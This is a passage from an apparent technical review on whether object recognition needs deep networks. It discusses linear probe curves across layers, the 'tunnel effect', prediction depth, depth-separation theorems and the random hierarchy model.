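Noise makes a comparison of two broad units less precise, but more units respond when the regions are broader. In two dimensions these effects can cancel. When s doubles, each unit's response changes half as quickly with the object's position. The relevant measure, Fisher information, depends on the square of this rate, so each unit contributes a quarter as much information about position. But four times as many units now respond, so the total stays the same if the regions are evenly spread over the visual field and the noise in each unit is independent and doesn't change with s.

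Majima and colleagues could predict horizontal position about equally well from areas with small and large receptive fields, which fits this argument. They attribute the lower scores for vertical position in the two highest areas to receptive fields whose centres were less spread out. On this account, how well the receptive fields cover the image matters more than how large they are.

Pooling is therefore a plausible explanation for a fall in position information when the pooling regions become very large or few. It is a poor explanation for a fall in pose information, because pooling can even make pose easier to read. None of these experiments compared probe curves from networks that differed only in their pooling, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

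### How many layers were measured?

A study that measures only two stages can't detect a peak between them. The monkey recordings compare V4 with IT, so information about position could have peaked between the two and begun to fall. In Sanghavi's vision transformer, the score for object boundaries peaked in the middle layers but was still higher at the last layer than at the input, so measuring only the input and last layer would have shown a rise.

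But sparse sampling can't explain every conflicting result. In the network that DiCarlo's laboratory trained to categorise objects, probes scored higher on position, size and pose at the top hidden layer than at the earlier layers the researchers tested. The scores could have peaked at a skipped layer, but the researchers would probably have noticed a fall spread over several layers, like the one in the 2015 charts.

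## Do probe curves show that many layers are necessary?

Probe curves do not show that many layers are necessary, because a curve only shows how one trained network distributes computation across its layers. Whether many layers are necessary depends on what networks with fewer layers could do. At most, a curve can show that a certain number of layers is enough.

### The argument and its missing premise

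Patel and colleagues wrote under their charts that "several layers are required for successful disentanglement". Their reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. In a trained five-layer network, probe accuracy for position and pose rises over several layers and then falls.
2. The network disentangles these variables while the accuracy rises, and marginalises them while it falls.
3. If a trained network spreads a job over several layers, no network with fewer layers can do that job.
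4. So recognising objects that vary in position and pose requires several layers.

Premise 1 is the observation, and premise 2 is an interpretation that the probes only partly support. The conclusion also depends on premise 3, which is false and doesn't appear in the 2015 report.

The five-pixel network described earlier gives a counterexample. It computed 20 pair detectors in one layer, which made position perfectly decodable, and took a maximum in the next. A slower network could build the same detectors one position at a time. Its first layer copies the pixels and adds the four detectors for the first position (two objects, two polarities). The second copies all of that and adds the four detectors for the second position, and so on. ReLU units can copy exactly here because no pixel is below −1, so ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1.

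A linear probe gets all four images right at every position that already has detectors. The old limit still applies at the other positions, so the probe can get four images right at one of them and two at each of the rest. After one layer, it can therefore get 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 of the 20 images right, or 70%.

| Layer | Position, slow network | Position, original network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 60% | 60% |
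| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% (maximum) |
| 3 | 90% | |
| 4 | 100% | |
| 5 | 100% | |
| 6 | 20% (maximum) | |

Both networks give the same output for every image. Two layers are enough, but someone who saw only the slow network's smooth rise-and-fall curve might conclude that the task needs six.

The theory behind the 2015 experiment doesn't support premise 3 either. It allows a one-layer model with a template for every combination of nuisance settings, so it supports only the weaker claim that depth reduces the number of units needed.

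Training can also produce gradual curves when the extra layers are provably unnecessary. A single matrix can always compute the same function as a deep linear network, yet the network's layers gradually bring the representations of images in the same class closer together. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) solves a case in which the speed of this clustering depends on the network's depth divided by its width. The slope of such a curve can therefore reflect the network's depth-to-width ratio as well as the difficulty of the task.

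### Comparing networks instead of layers

Repairing the argument would require varying the number of layers. One could render the same objects at several levels of nuisance variation and, at each level, train networks with one, two, three and more layers. Let L(v) be the smallest number of layers with which a network reaches a chosen accuracy on new objects at level v. If the 2015 claim is right, L(v) should rise with v.

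The shallower networks should get extra width, so that they don't fail merely for lack of units. The categories and the number of training images should stay the same at every level of variation. Each network needs several training runs with well-chosen settings, because training can fail to find a solution that exists. As secondary evidence, probes could show whether the peaks for position and pose move to later layers as the variation grows.

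Counting nuisance variables would be a poor way to set the levels, because some are much harder to handle than others. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals while controlling how far each object moved, changed size, turned in the picture plane or rotated in depth. Rotation in depth was by far the hardest for people and for two convolutional networks, and position was the easiest. With the widest variation and natural backgrounds, people were about 20 percentage points more accurate when the objects didn't rotate in depth. A convolutional network may need no extra layers to handle changes in position, because it applies the same filters everywhere, but it may need several to handle rotation.

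### How a curve can show that fewer layers are enough

If a linear probe on layer 7 is as accurate as the whole network, then seven layers and a linear classifier are enough for the task. A probe curve can therefore set an upper limit on the depth a task needs, but not a lower one.

The 128-layer digit classifier described earlier is an extreme case. Since Alain and Bengio found no useful signal in its bypassed first half, at most 64 of its layers were helping to classify the digits. They report probe results after 2,000 minibatches of training, so the bypassed layers might have become useful later. But the network was already learning the task without them, and nobody could have known that from its depth or its training loss.

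Ordinary networks can have a milder version of the same surplus. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted linear probes to every layer of several image classifiers and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Compared with the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has ten categories, CINIC-10 has several times as many images in the same number of categories, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in a hundred categories.

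| Network | Dataset | First layer at 95% | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

Training on more categories moved the start of the tunnel later, by nine layers in ResNet-34 but only one in VGG-19, while training on more images did not move it later. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at about the fourth layer, so adding layers only made the tunnel longer.

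The 95% threshold is fairly loose. If a network is 94% accurate, a probe can pass the threshold with 89.3% accuracy, making almost twice as many errors as the network. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, going from 95% to 98% of the final accuracy took nine more layers.

The start of the tunnel also doesn't show how much depth a task needs, because it varies between architectures trained on the same task. On CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 7 in VGG-19, layer 13 in ResNet-18 and layer 20 in ResNet-34. Width had a small and inconsistent effect. With a quarter of the usual channels, the tunnel began one layer later in VGG-19 and two layers later in ResNet-18. In ResNet-34, it began later in both the narrower and the wider versions than in the standard one.

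Masarczyk and colleagues also tested more directly how many layers are necessary. They trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch on two halves of CIFAR-10, one after the other. Versions with at least as many layers as the original's extractor performed about as well as the original, and shorter ones did worse. Here the probe curve gave a good estimate of how many layers a VGG network of that width needed. Similarly, *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) found that going from 16 to 19 layers in such networks added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But confirming the probe estimate required training shorter networks, and a wider network with fewer layers might have done as well.

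### Why the later layers are not idle

The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's. Yet when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, the network's performance dropped significantly.

This is compatible with the probe results. A new linear probe can decode the category directly from layer 7, but the network's own output layer receives that information only after it has passed through the tunnel. The output layer learned to classify the activations that the trained tunnel produces, and random weights produce different ones. So this network depends on its later layers even if the task can be done without them.

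The later layers also compress the activations. In VGG-19, images of the same category moved closer together through the tunnel while the categories moved apart. The number of directions with appreciable variance fell to roughly ten, which is the number of categories. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) trained networks at seven depths from 2 to 34 and found that clustering at the last layer was more pronounced in deeper networks.

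Accuracy alone would not show this kind of progress. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which predict the labels of new rows in a table from rows with known labels. A linear probe could already read the class well at layer 2, but until near the output, rows matched the most similar class only slightly more closely than the next one. On harder tasks, the correct class also took more layers to stand out from the others.

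The layers that compress the representation add almost nothing to performance on the original task, and they can make the network less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten categories from CIFAR-100. In most cases, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell.

### What later studies found

Long tunnels come partly from training on small, simple datasets. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear probes. They measured each network's tunnel by how much probe accuracy on other datasets fell between the best layer and the last hidden layer. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had almost none. Among eight widely used networks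 trained on all of ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak.

Training on more categories, on randomly altered images and at higher resolution all weakened the tunnel. The number of categories mattered even when the number of images stayed at 10,000, whereas adding images without adding categories made little difference. Excess parameters, which Masarczyk and colleagues had proposed as the main cause, had only a minor effect here.

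The two definitions of the tunnel can give very different starting layers. In a 17-layer VGG-style network trained on small images from a hundred ImageNet categories, accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the network's own task didn't reach 95% of the final accuracy until layer 14. Layer 14 is the relevant figure for judging how many layers are necessary. It is twice the figure for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, so many fewer layers were surplus on this harder task.

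Later layers can also learn things specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on one half of CIFAR-10's categories and then on the other half, saving the extractor and tunnel each time. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel left accuracy on the first half unchanged, at about 92%. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and a hundred ImageNet categories, and accuracy fell from 74% to 54%. Their tunnel began where the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy, so even layers beyond that point had learned something the network's accuracy depended on.

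Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, used the tunnel to shorten networks. They tracked the ratio of within-category to between-category variance at each layer, and counted a layer as compressing if its ratio had fallen below its value after the first pass through the data. Once the set of compressing layers had stayed the same for 15 passes, they removed the compressing layers at the end of the network, attached a linear classifier and continued training.

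Shortening the networks removed between 35% and 94% of their parameters. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the shortened networks ranked slightly better on average than the full ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the layers in these networks were therefore unnecessary for the task.

When Sciandra and colleagues trained shortened networks from scratch, some that ended too early did much worse than longer ones, even though the shorter networks had more parameters. They conclude that depth mattered more than the number of parameters. However, the additional parameters were in the final linear classifier, which took its input from a larger layer. A bigger linear classifier can't replace a nonlinear layer, so this comparison doesn't test whether a shallow network with more hidden units would have done as well.

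### How many layers does each image need?

An average over a dataset can hide large differences between images. A clear picture of a shirt might need much less processing than a strangely lit one. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposes prediction depth, a measure for single images.

At each layer, the 30 training images whose activations are closest to those of the image in question vote on its category. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. Suppose the votes at layers 0 (the pixels) to 4 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, and the network's final answer is "dog". The prediction depth is then 3, because the vote at layer 2 was still for "cat".

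Images that looked typical of their category tended to have small prediction depths, while predictions for confusing or mislabelled images often settled only at the output. Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, followed by photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking of images by depth was similar across training runs and fairly similar across architectures, especially between ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Answers with a small prediction depth were also more likely to be correct. Researchers still use prediction depth to study example difficulty, as in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

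Prediction depth is the layer at which a particular network's answer settles, so, like a probe curve, it doesn't show how many layers an image needs. That layer can depend heavily on the network. When Baldock and colleagues intervened to reduce the margin by which the winning category beat the others at the output, the network made its predictions only in the last hidden layers, even though the images were no harder.

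A large prediction depth can also have causes other than nuisance variation, such as a wrong label that the network may have to memorise. And since the votes depend on distances between activations, a nuisance variable with a large effect can make the votes wrong at a layer where a linear probe could classify the objects perfectly. Prediction depth could still help test the 2015 claim if someone computed it for rendered objects in known poses and positions. The four datasets that Baldock and colleagues used don't have pose or position labels.

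### Has anyone varied the nuisance variables?

In their tunnel experiments, Masarczyk and colleagues varied the categories, the number of images, and the depth and width of the networks, but not how much the objects moved or turned. Two other studies come closer to the experiment needed to test the 2015 claim.

In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) rendered images of planes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships at seven levels of variation in size, position and rotation. They trained linear classifiers to predict the category from each layer of seven pretrained networks, most of which had eight layers. The results below are for plain backgrounds and exclude one network, OverFeat, which did poorly throughout.

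| Variation in the images | Layers at which a linear classifier did well |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (little or none) | Almost all layers, and even the pixels, gave perfect accuracy |
| Level 4 (intermediate) | Layer 4 and above matched people |
| Level 7 (widest) | Only layers 5 to 7 matched people |

As nuisance variation grew, a linear classifier needed features from deeper layers to match human accuracy. The depth claim predicts this pattern, and the study is the best evidence for the claim among those that use probes. But the study varied only the probe images. It used the same networks, trained on ordinary photographs, at every level of variation. A four-layer network trained on the level 7 images might have classified them well.

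Backgrounds also complicated the result. With natural backgrounds and almost no variation in the objects, most networks gave their best accuracy at layer 2 and did worse at later layers.

Kheradpisheh and colleagues also found that a linear classifier on the pixels was only about 30% accurate at the widest variation, where guessing would give 20%. They take this as confirmation that recognising objects despite such changes requires a multi-layered network. The result suggests that a linear classifier on the pixels isn't enough, but one hidden layer might be. They also tested HMAX, an older shallow model. It did far worse than the deep networks, but they think the main reason is probably that it picks its features at random from the training images instead of learning which ones are useful.

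Harun and colleagues did change nuisance variation during training, by training each type of network with and without random crops and left–right flips. These change an object's position, size and facing direction but not its category. Adding crops and flips moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22 in one network, and from block 11 to block 15 in another. On average, the last hidden layer's accuracy on other datasets was 78% of the best layer's with crops and flips, and 64% without them.

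They suggest that the number of layers before the tunnel is proportional to the diversity of the training images, which is similar to Patel and colleagues' claim about nuisance variation. The evidence for proportionality is weak because the alterations were either on or off. The start of the tunnel in this study is also the layer that works best for *other* datasets, so its shift doesn't show that the original task needed more layers. The study used only two depths for each type of network, so it couldn't find the smallest depth that works for the altered images.

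In the work on spatial variables described earlier, Xie and colleagues controlled the range of nuisance variation during training more finely, but they compared the networks' representations, not the number of layers needed. None of these studies measured how the minimum number of layers needed changes as the nuisance variation in training increases.

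## Could a network with few layers do the same job in principle?

Yes, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace this universal approximation result to three papers from 1989 that used S-shaped units. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that it holds for units with any continuous response that isn't a polynomial, including ReLUs. So depth isn't strictly necessary, but it can reduce the number of units or the amount of training data needed.

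For a function of one input, the units are easy to count. If the input lies between 0 and 1 and the function never changes faster than C per unit of input, we can divide the input range into C/ε equal intervals and put a threshold unit at the start of each one. Each unit switches on when the input reaches its interval and adds the function's change since the previous interval. The resulting staircase stays within ε of the function. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, this takes 500 units.

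With d inputs, a similar construction divides the input space into cubes of side δ and takes on the order of (1/δ)^d units (the ReLU version also uses a second hidden layer). For an image of 100 pixels and δ = 0.1, that is 10^100 units. But this construction treats the function as a lookup table, and many functions need fewer units. In 1993 Barron identified a class of functions, defined by a bound on their Fourier transforms, for which the error of a one-hidden-layer network with m units falls like 1/√m, regardless of the number of inputs.

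Fitting a fixed set of training images takes few units. Baum proved in 1988 that about N/d threshold units in one hidden layer can divide N points in d dimensions into any two groups, as long as no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 17 units. A network that can fit any labels may still misclassify new images, so the amount of data matters as much as the number of units.

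### Counting templates

Patel and colleagues' rendering model gives a reason to expect deeper networks to need fewer units. With n nuisance variables of k values each, storing a template for every combination, as the five-pixel network did, takes kⁿ templates per object. Removing the variables one at a time takes only n × k options in total. A network can also remove several at once, and the table shows these cases for the earlier example of ten levels with ten options each.

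| Variables removed per stage | Stages | Options per stage | Total options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Even on this account, ten variables don't require ten stages. A network with five stages needs only five times the resources of one with ten, and the resources needed become impractical only when the network is very shallow.

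Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, prove a trade-off of this kind for fractals. Their fractal consists of r small copies of itself, each made of r smaller copies, and so on for n levels. The network has to decide whether a point lies inside the fractal. Each block of layers folds the r copies onto one another, so the next block can treat them as one. Folding removes a nuisance variable, which is the copy the point came from. In d dimensions, this takes a width of 5dr and about 2n layers. Dividing the depth by s raises the width to 5drˢ. They also prove that making the network shallower requires some exponential growth in width.

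The saving is possible when a stage can remove one variable without using the values of the others. Brightness and position meet this condition if the object is on a black background. Dividing the image by its total brightness works wherever the object is, and sliding one template across the result then handles position. Lighting direction and pose are harder to separate, because the shading on a mug depends on both. A stage that corrects the shading before the network has computed the pose may need a different correction for every combination of lighting direction and pose. The rendering model excludes this problem by assuming that each level of detail has its own matrix.

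In the worst case, such as when a coin toss assigns a class to each of the kⁿ combinations, no variable can be removed separately. Telgarsky (2016) proves in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that a network with p adjustable weights in l layers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of such labels wrong once their number exceeds about 8pl² times a logarithmic factor. For 100 weights in ten layers, that limit is roughly a million labels, far fewer than ten billion. Depth reduces the number of units needed only when the task has a structure that the layers can use.

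The template count also doesn't prove that a shallow network must be large, because a single layer may be able to do the task more efficiently than by storing templates. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, give the example of parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. With 20 inputs, storing templates would take 524,288 odd patterns, but one hidden layer of 20 threshold units is enough. The first unit switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output adds them with alternating weights of +1 and −1. To show that a task needs depth, one has to rule out every shallow network, including those that don't store templates.

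### Invariance in a single stage

One stage of matching and pooling can be enough to remove a nuisance variable completely. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2014) builds a theory of visual recognition on this fact. The theory's basic module stores a template and all its transformed versions, matches each version with the image, and pools the results.

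For example, on a ring of four pixels, a template with two adjacent pixels lit has four shifted versions. The table shows how well each one matches an image and a shifted copy of that image.

| Stored version | Match with 1, 2, 0, 0 | Match with 0, 1, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shifting the image only rearranges the four numbers, so their maximum, their average and their histogram all stay the same. In general, if g is a transformation such as a shift, I the image and t the template, then

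⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩

where the angle brackets denote the match, a sum of products over the pixels. Transforming the image has the same effect as transforming the template the opposite way, and the module has already stored every transformed template.

Identifying an object takes more than one template, because different images can give the same pooled result. Anselmi and colleagues prove that the number of templates needed to tell images apart grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. The templates don't have to show the objects to be recognised, so a system that has stored how some objects look as they move and turn can recognise a new one after a single view.

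This reduces the number of templates needed, because all objects can share the same stored versions. But each template still needs a version for every combination of transformations, so the factor of kⁿ remains. The invariance is exact only for certain transformations, such as shifts and rotations in the image plane. For an object turning in depth, it is approximate and requires templates that resemble the object, such as other faces for a face.

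Anselmi and colleagues give two main reasons for using a hierarchy. A visual system needs invariant descriptions of the parts of a scene as well as of the whole image, and some distortions are simple within each small region but complicated over the whole. They add that a hierarchy can reuse parts, and that it handles clutter better because it describes patches of several sizes. They concede that separate single-layer modules could process the whole image and its parts in parallel. These are good reasons to build vision systems in layers, but they don't imply that recognising an isolated object in different positions requires more than one stage.

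### Functions that provably need depth

Some functions need either depth or an enormous number of units. Authors count layers differently. Several include the output layer, so Eldan and Shamir's "two-layer" network has one hidden layer.

Telgarsky's functions are sawtooth waves. The building block is a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Two ReLUs can compute it:

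m(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

Feeding the output back into the same function gives two triangles, because m(x) covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further repetition doubles the number of triangles. Applying the function ten times takes a network with 20 ReLUs in ten layers and produces a wave with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer adds the outputs of its ReLUs together, and each ReLU contributes at most one bend, so it needs at least 1,023 ReLUs to produce the same wave.

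To turn this into a theorem about approximation, Telgarsky counts how often a function crosses the value ½. A function with few crossings approximates one with many poorly. The upper bound on the number of crossings has the number of layers in the exponent and the number of units only in the base, so a shallow network must have few crossings unless it has a huge number of units. Telgarsky proves that for every k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. A version of the theorem also covers networks with units that compute a maximum.

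For k = 20, the theorem compares a network of 16,008 layers with networks of at most 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a tighter version, in which the deep network needs on the order of k² layers, but this still doesn't separate five layers from four. The wave also gets steeper with every repetition, so a tiny change in the input can flip the output, whereas such a change usually doesn't alter object identity.

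Eldan and Shamir found a function that a network with two hidden layers can approximate with far fewer units than a network with one. The function's value depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. In the network with two hidden layers, the first computes the square of each coordinate, and the second applies a function of one variable to their sum. The width needed grows roughly as d^4.75, where d is the input dimension. With one hidden layer, the squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with d. This holds for almost any type of unit and for weights of any size.

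*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) explains the intuition. Each unit in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, whereas a function of distance varies in all of them. Eldan and Shamir's proof makes this precise with the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. After they weight the functions by how likely each input is, the transform of a network with w units lies inside w narrow tubes through the origin. When the number of dimensions d is high, these tubes cover only about w × e^(−d) of a large sphere. The transform of a function of distance is spread evenly over every direction. Eldan and Shamir chose such a function with plenty of high frequencies, so most of its transform falls outside the tubes unless w is exponentially large.

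Only the distance matters in this problem, so the direction of the input is a nuisance variable. Specifying the direction takes d − 1 coordinates, but two hidden layers are enough for every d. The theorem therefore supports the idea that removing nuisance variables can take more than one hidden layer, but not the idea that removing more of them always takes more layers.

#### An extra layer for every level

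For a decade, nobody could prove a comparable gap between fixed depths beyond one and two hidden layers. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths. For every h ≥ 1, there is a function of d inputs that a ReLU network with h + 1 hidden layers computes exactly with a width of order d⁴. On this function, any network with h hidden layers and a width of at most 2ᵈ/(2dh) has a squared error of at least 1/24. With 50 inputs and h = 2, the width limit is about 5.6 trillion units per layer, while d⁴ is 6.25 million.

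The construction starts with a simple function and puts 2ᵈ tiny copies of it in separate cubes. It then makes 2ᵈ copies of the result, and so on. Safran arranges the cubes so that no hyperplane can cut more than d of them. Each unit in a network's first layer switches on or off along one hyperplane, so w units can cut at most wd cubes. Inside each of the other cubes, every unit stays on or stays off, so the first layer is linear there and can be merged into the second. On those cubes the network effectively has one fewer hidden layer, but it still has to compute the previous function in the series. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a linear function, which can't fit even the original simple function.

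Which cube the input is in doesn't affect the answer, so it is a nuisance variable. The efficient network uses one hidden layer to remove each level of cubes. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the 2015 claim, because each further level of nuisance variation requires another layer or exponentially more units. But the cubes' size relative to the space between them shrinks roughly like 2^(−d³), up to a constant in the exponent. Ordinary digital images store 256 levels of brightness per colour, so they couldn't represent such small differences.

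It is mostly unknown whether similar gaps exist for less extreme functions. Safran proves a gap between networks with two and three hidden layers for exact computation, using a function that is defined on an ordinary cube and isn't especially steep. For approximation, however, an earlier result shows that one hidden layer of moderate width can reach any fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function's steepness doesn't grow with d.

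*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) proves another trade-off for exact computation, this time with inputs of zeros and ones. As Safran summarises it, a network of constant width can compute the function in n + 1 layers, but a network with r layers needs a width w satisfying wʳ ≥ 2ⁿ, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, ten layers would need a width of about 1,000, and five layers would need about a million.

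Researchers don't fully know how many layers a ReLU network needs to compute even the maximum, the operation that marginalises a nuisance variable. One hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers exactly. Comparing the numbers in pairs, then comparing the winners, works for any number of inputs, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of that number. Safran reports that two hidden layers suffice for up to ten numbers and that nobody knows whether they suffice for eleven. These limits don't apply to networks with max pooling or maxout units, which have the operation built in.

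Progress is slow because, for networks with three or more hidden layers, a proof that greater depth saves exponentially many units would also settle old questions about threshold circuits, whose units output only 0 or 1. This holds when the functions and inputs are reasonably well behaved. Safran's result avoids this obstacle because of its extreme scale. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) still described the first of these questions, a strong lower bound on the size of two-layer threshold circuits, as a major open problem.

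### Functions that need depth can be hard to learn

A deep network may be able to represent a function but not learn it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show this with the Cantor set, the fractal left after repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval. Positive examples come from the intervals that remain after n steps, and negative examples come from the gaps. A shallow network can get many of the negative examples right by recognising the large gaps if the examples come from gaps of all sizes, but it does little better than guessing if they all come from the smallest gaps.

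In that second case, gradient descent fails for deep networks too. A randomly initialized network has so few bends that probably none falls inside the tiny intervals that contain the data, so the network is linear on each interval. Positive and negative examples balance within each interval, so with high probability the gradient is exactly zero. Training then can't start, and the network gets half of its answers wrong. In practice, training uses random samples, which make the gradient fluctuate around zero, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is too flat for this to help.

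The theorem covers one family of one-dimensional examples and one way of choosing the starting weights. They conjecture more generally that if shallow networks can do hardly better than chance on a task, gradient descent will fail on it at any depth. In their experiments on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels, deeper networks did better than shallow ones when the negative examples were spread over all the levels. As more of the negative examples came from the finest level, even the best five-layer networks did much worse. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, shifting the negative examples to the finest level made no difference to networks that were wide enough.

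If the conjecture is right, a shallow network should have some success at any task that deep networks learn in practice. The theorems about sawtooth waves and distant cubes would then have little bearing on recognition, however sound they are.

### The random hierarchy model

The random hierarchy model is an artificial task that deep networks can learn from far fewer examples than shallow ones need. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* introduced the model and measured this difference by training networks. The model is a set of rules for writing out a class label in ever finer detail. Each of n_c classes can be written as any of m different groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can be written as any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different features.

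A small case has two levels, with s = 2 and m = 2. Suppose class 1 can be written as PQ or QR, and the features as follows:

- P is *ab* or *ca*.
- Q is *bb* or *ac*.
- R is *cc* or *ba*.

Then *abbb* and *caac* both belong to class 1, because both spell PQ. Swapping *ab* for *ca* never changes the class, so the choice between them is a nuisance variable. In this model, such interchangeable groups are called synonyms. They are like different views of an eye in face recognition, except that the model involves no movement or rotation.

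An input has d = sᴸ features and involves (d − 1)/(s − 1) choices between synonyms, each with m options. The number of possible inputs is therefore

P_max = n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1))

which has the same form as the template count. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* found that networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs as training examples, even to get their error down to 70% of the chance level. Networks with at least L hidden layers got theirs below 10% of chance with about

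P* ≈ n_c × mᴸ

examples. The table works through a case with eight classes, eight features at each level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Features in an input | sᴸ | 8 |
| Choices between synonyms | (d − 1)/(s − 1) | 7 |
| Possible inputs | 8 × 8⁷ | 16,777,216 |
| Examples a deep network needs | 8 × 8³ | 4,096 |

The deep network needs about one in 4,000 of the possible inputs. The figure for shallow networks is extrapolated from experiments that used only two levels. The researchers widened every network until extra units stopped helping, so width wasn't the limiting factor. Convolution doesn't fully explain the deep networks' success, because fully connected networks that were deep enough gave similar results.

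#### Where the formula comes from

A network can discover synonyms, groups that mean the same thing, by counting. Within each class, synonyms appear equally often, while other groups usually don't. The frequencies of non-synonyms differ by a relative amount of about √(mv/mᴸ), where v is the number of features at each level. With P training examples, the random error in the measured frequencies is about √(n_c × mv/P). The differences become detectable when this error falls to the same size, at P = n_c × mᴸ.

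To see whether trained networks use the synonyms, the researchers swapped them in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. Activations became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level from the second layer on, at the next level from the third, and so on. In the example above, three levels contain seven nuisance variables, and the network removes the variation from all the variables on a level at the same time. The number of layers here therefore depends on the depth of the hierarchy, and counting the nuisance variables would overstate it.

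The experiments compared networks with one hidden layer to networks at least as deep as the hierarchy, so they don't show the minimum number of layers needed. Two hidden layers might do fairly well on a three-level hierarchy. The experiments also show that depth alone isn't enough. When the researchers chose the rules so that every low-level group was equally common in all classes, deep networks stayed close to chance, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This agrees with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture, since those rules removed the simple statistics that a shallow network could use. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the "lazy" regime, in which training barely changes the hidden layers.

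#### What has been proved since

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about mᴸ examples, under mild conditions on the rules. Their network trains one layer at a time, unlike most networks in practice. They identify three conditions that together make this possible:

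- The answer is correlated with the low-level features, so the first layer can learn something before the others have learned anything.
- A layer that fits this signal doesn't also fit parts of the task that belong to later layers.
- Fitting the signal produces features that the next layer can use.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, again trained layer by layer. The task has many labels, some simple and some built from simpler ones, and neither the network nor the training method needs information about which are which.

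Both results are about what deep networks can learn. The corresponding claim about shallow networks, that they need a number of examples exponential in the length of the input, is still a conjecture. Ren and colleagues describe the support for it as numerical results and heuristic arguments.

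## What happens to recognition when the number of layers is changed?

Adding layers usually makes a network better at recognising objects, but no experiment has found a number of layers below which recognition fails regardless of the network's width and design. There is good evidence that, up to a point, deeper networks are more accurate than shallower ones with the same number of parameters (adjustable weights). There is weaker evidence that depth helps more when objects vary more in position, size and pose. Recognition has a minimum depth only relative to a chosen accuracy, a limit on parameters and a type of layer.

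### Deeper networks and wider variation

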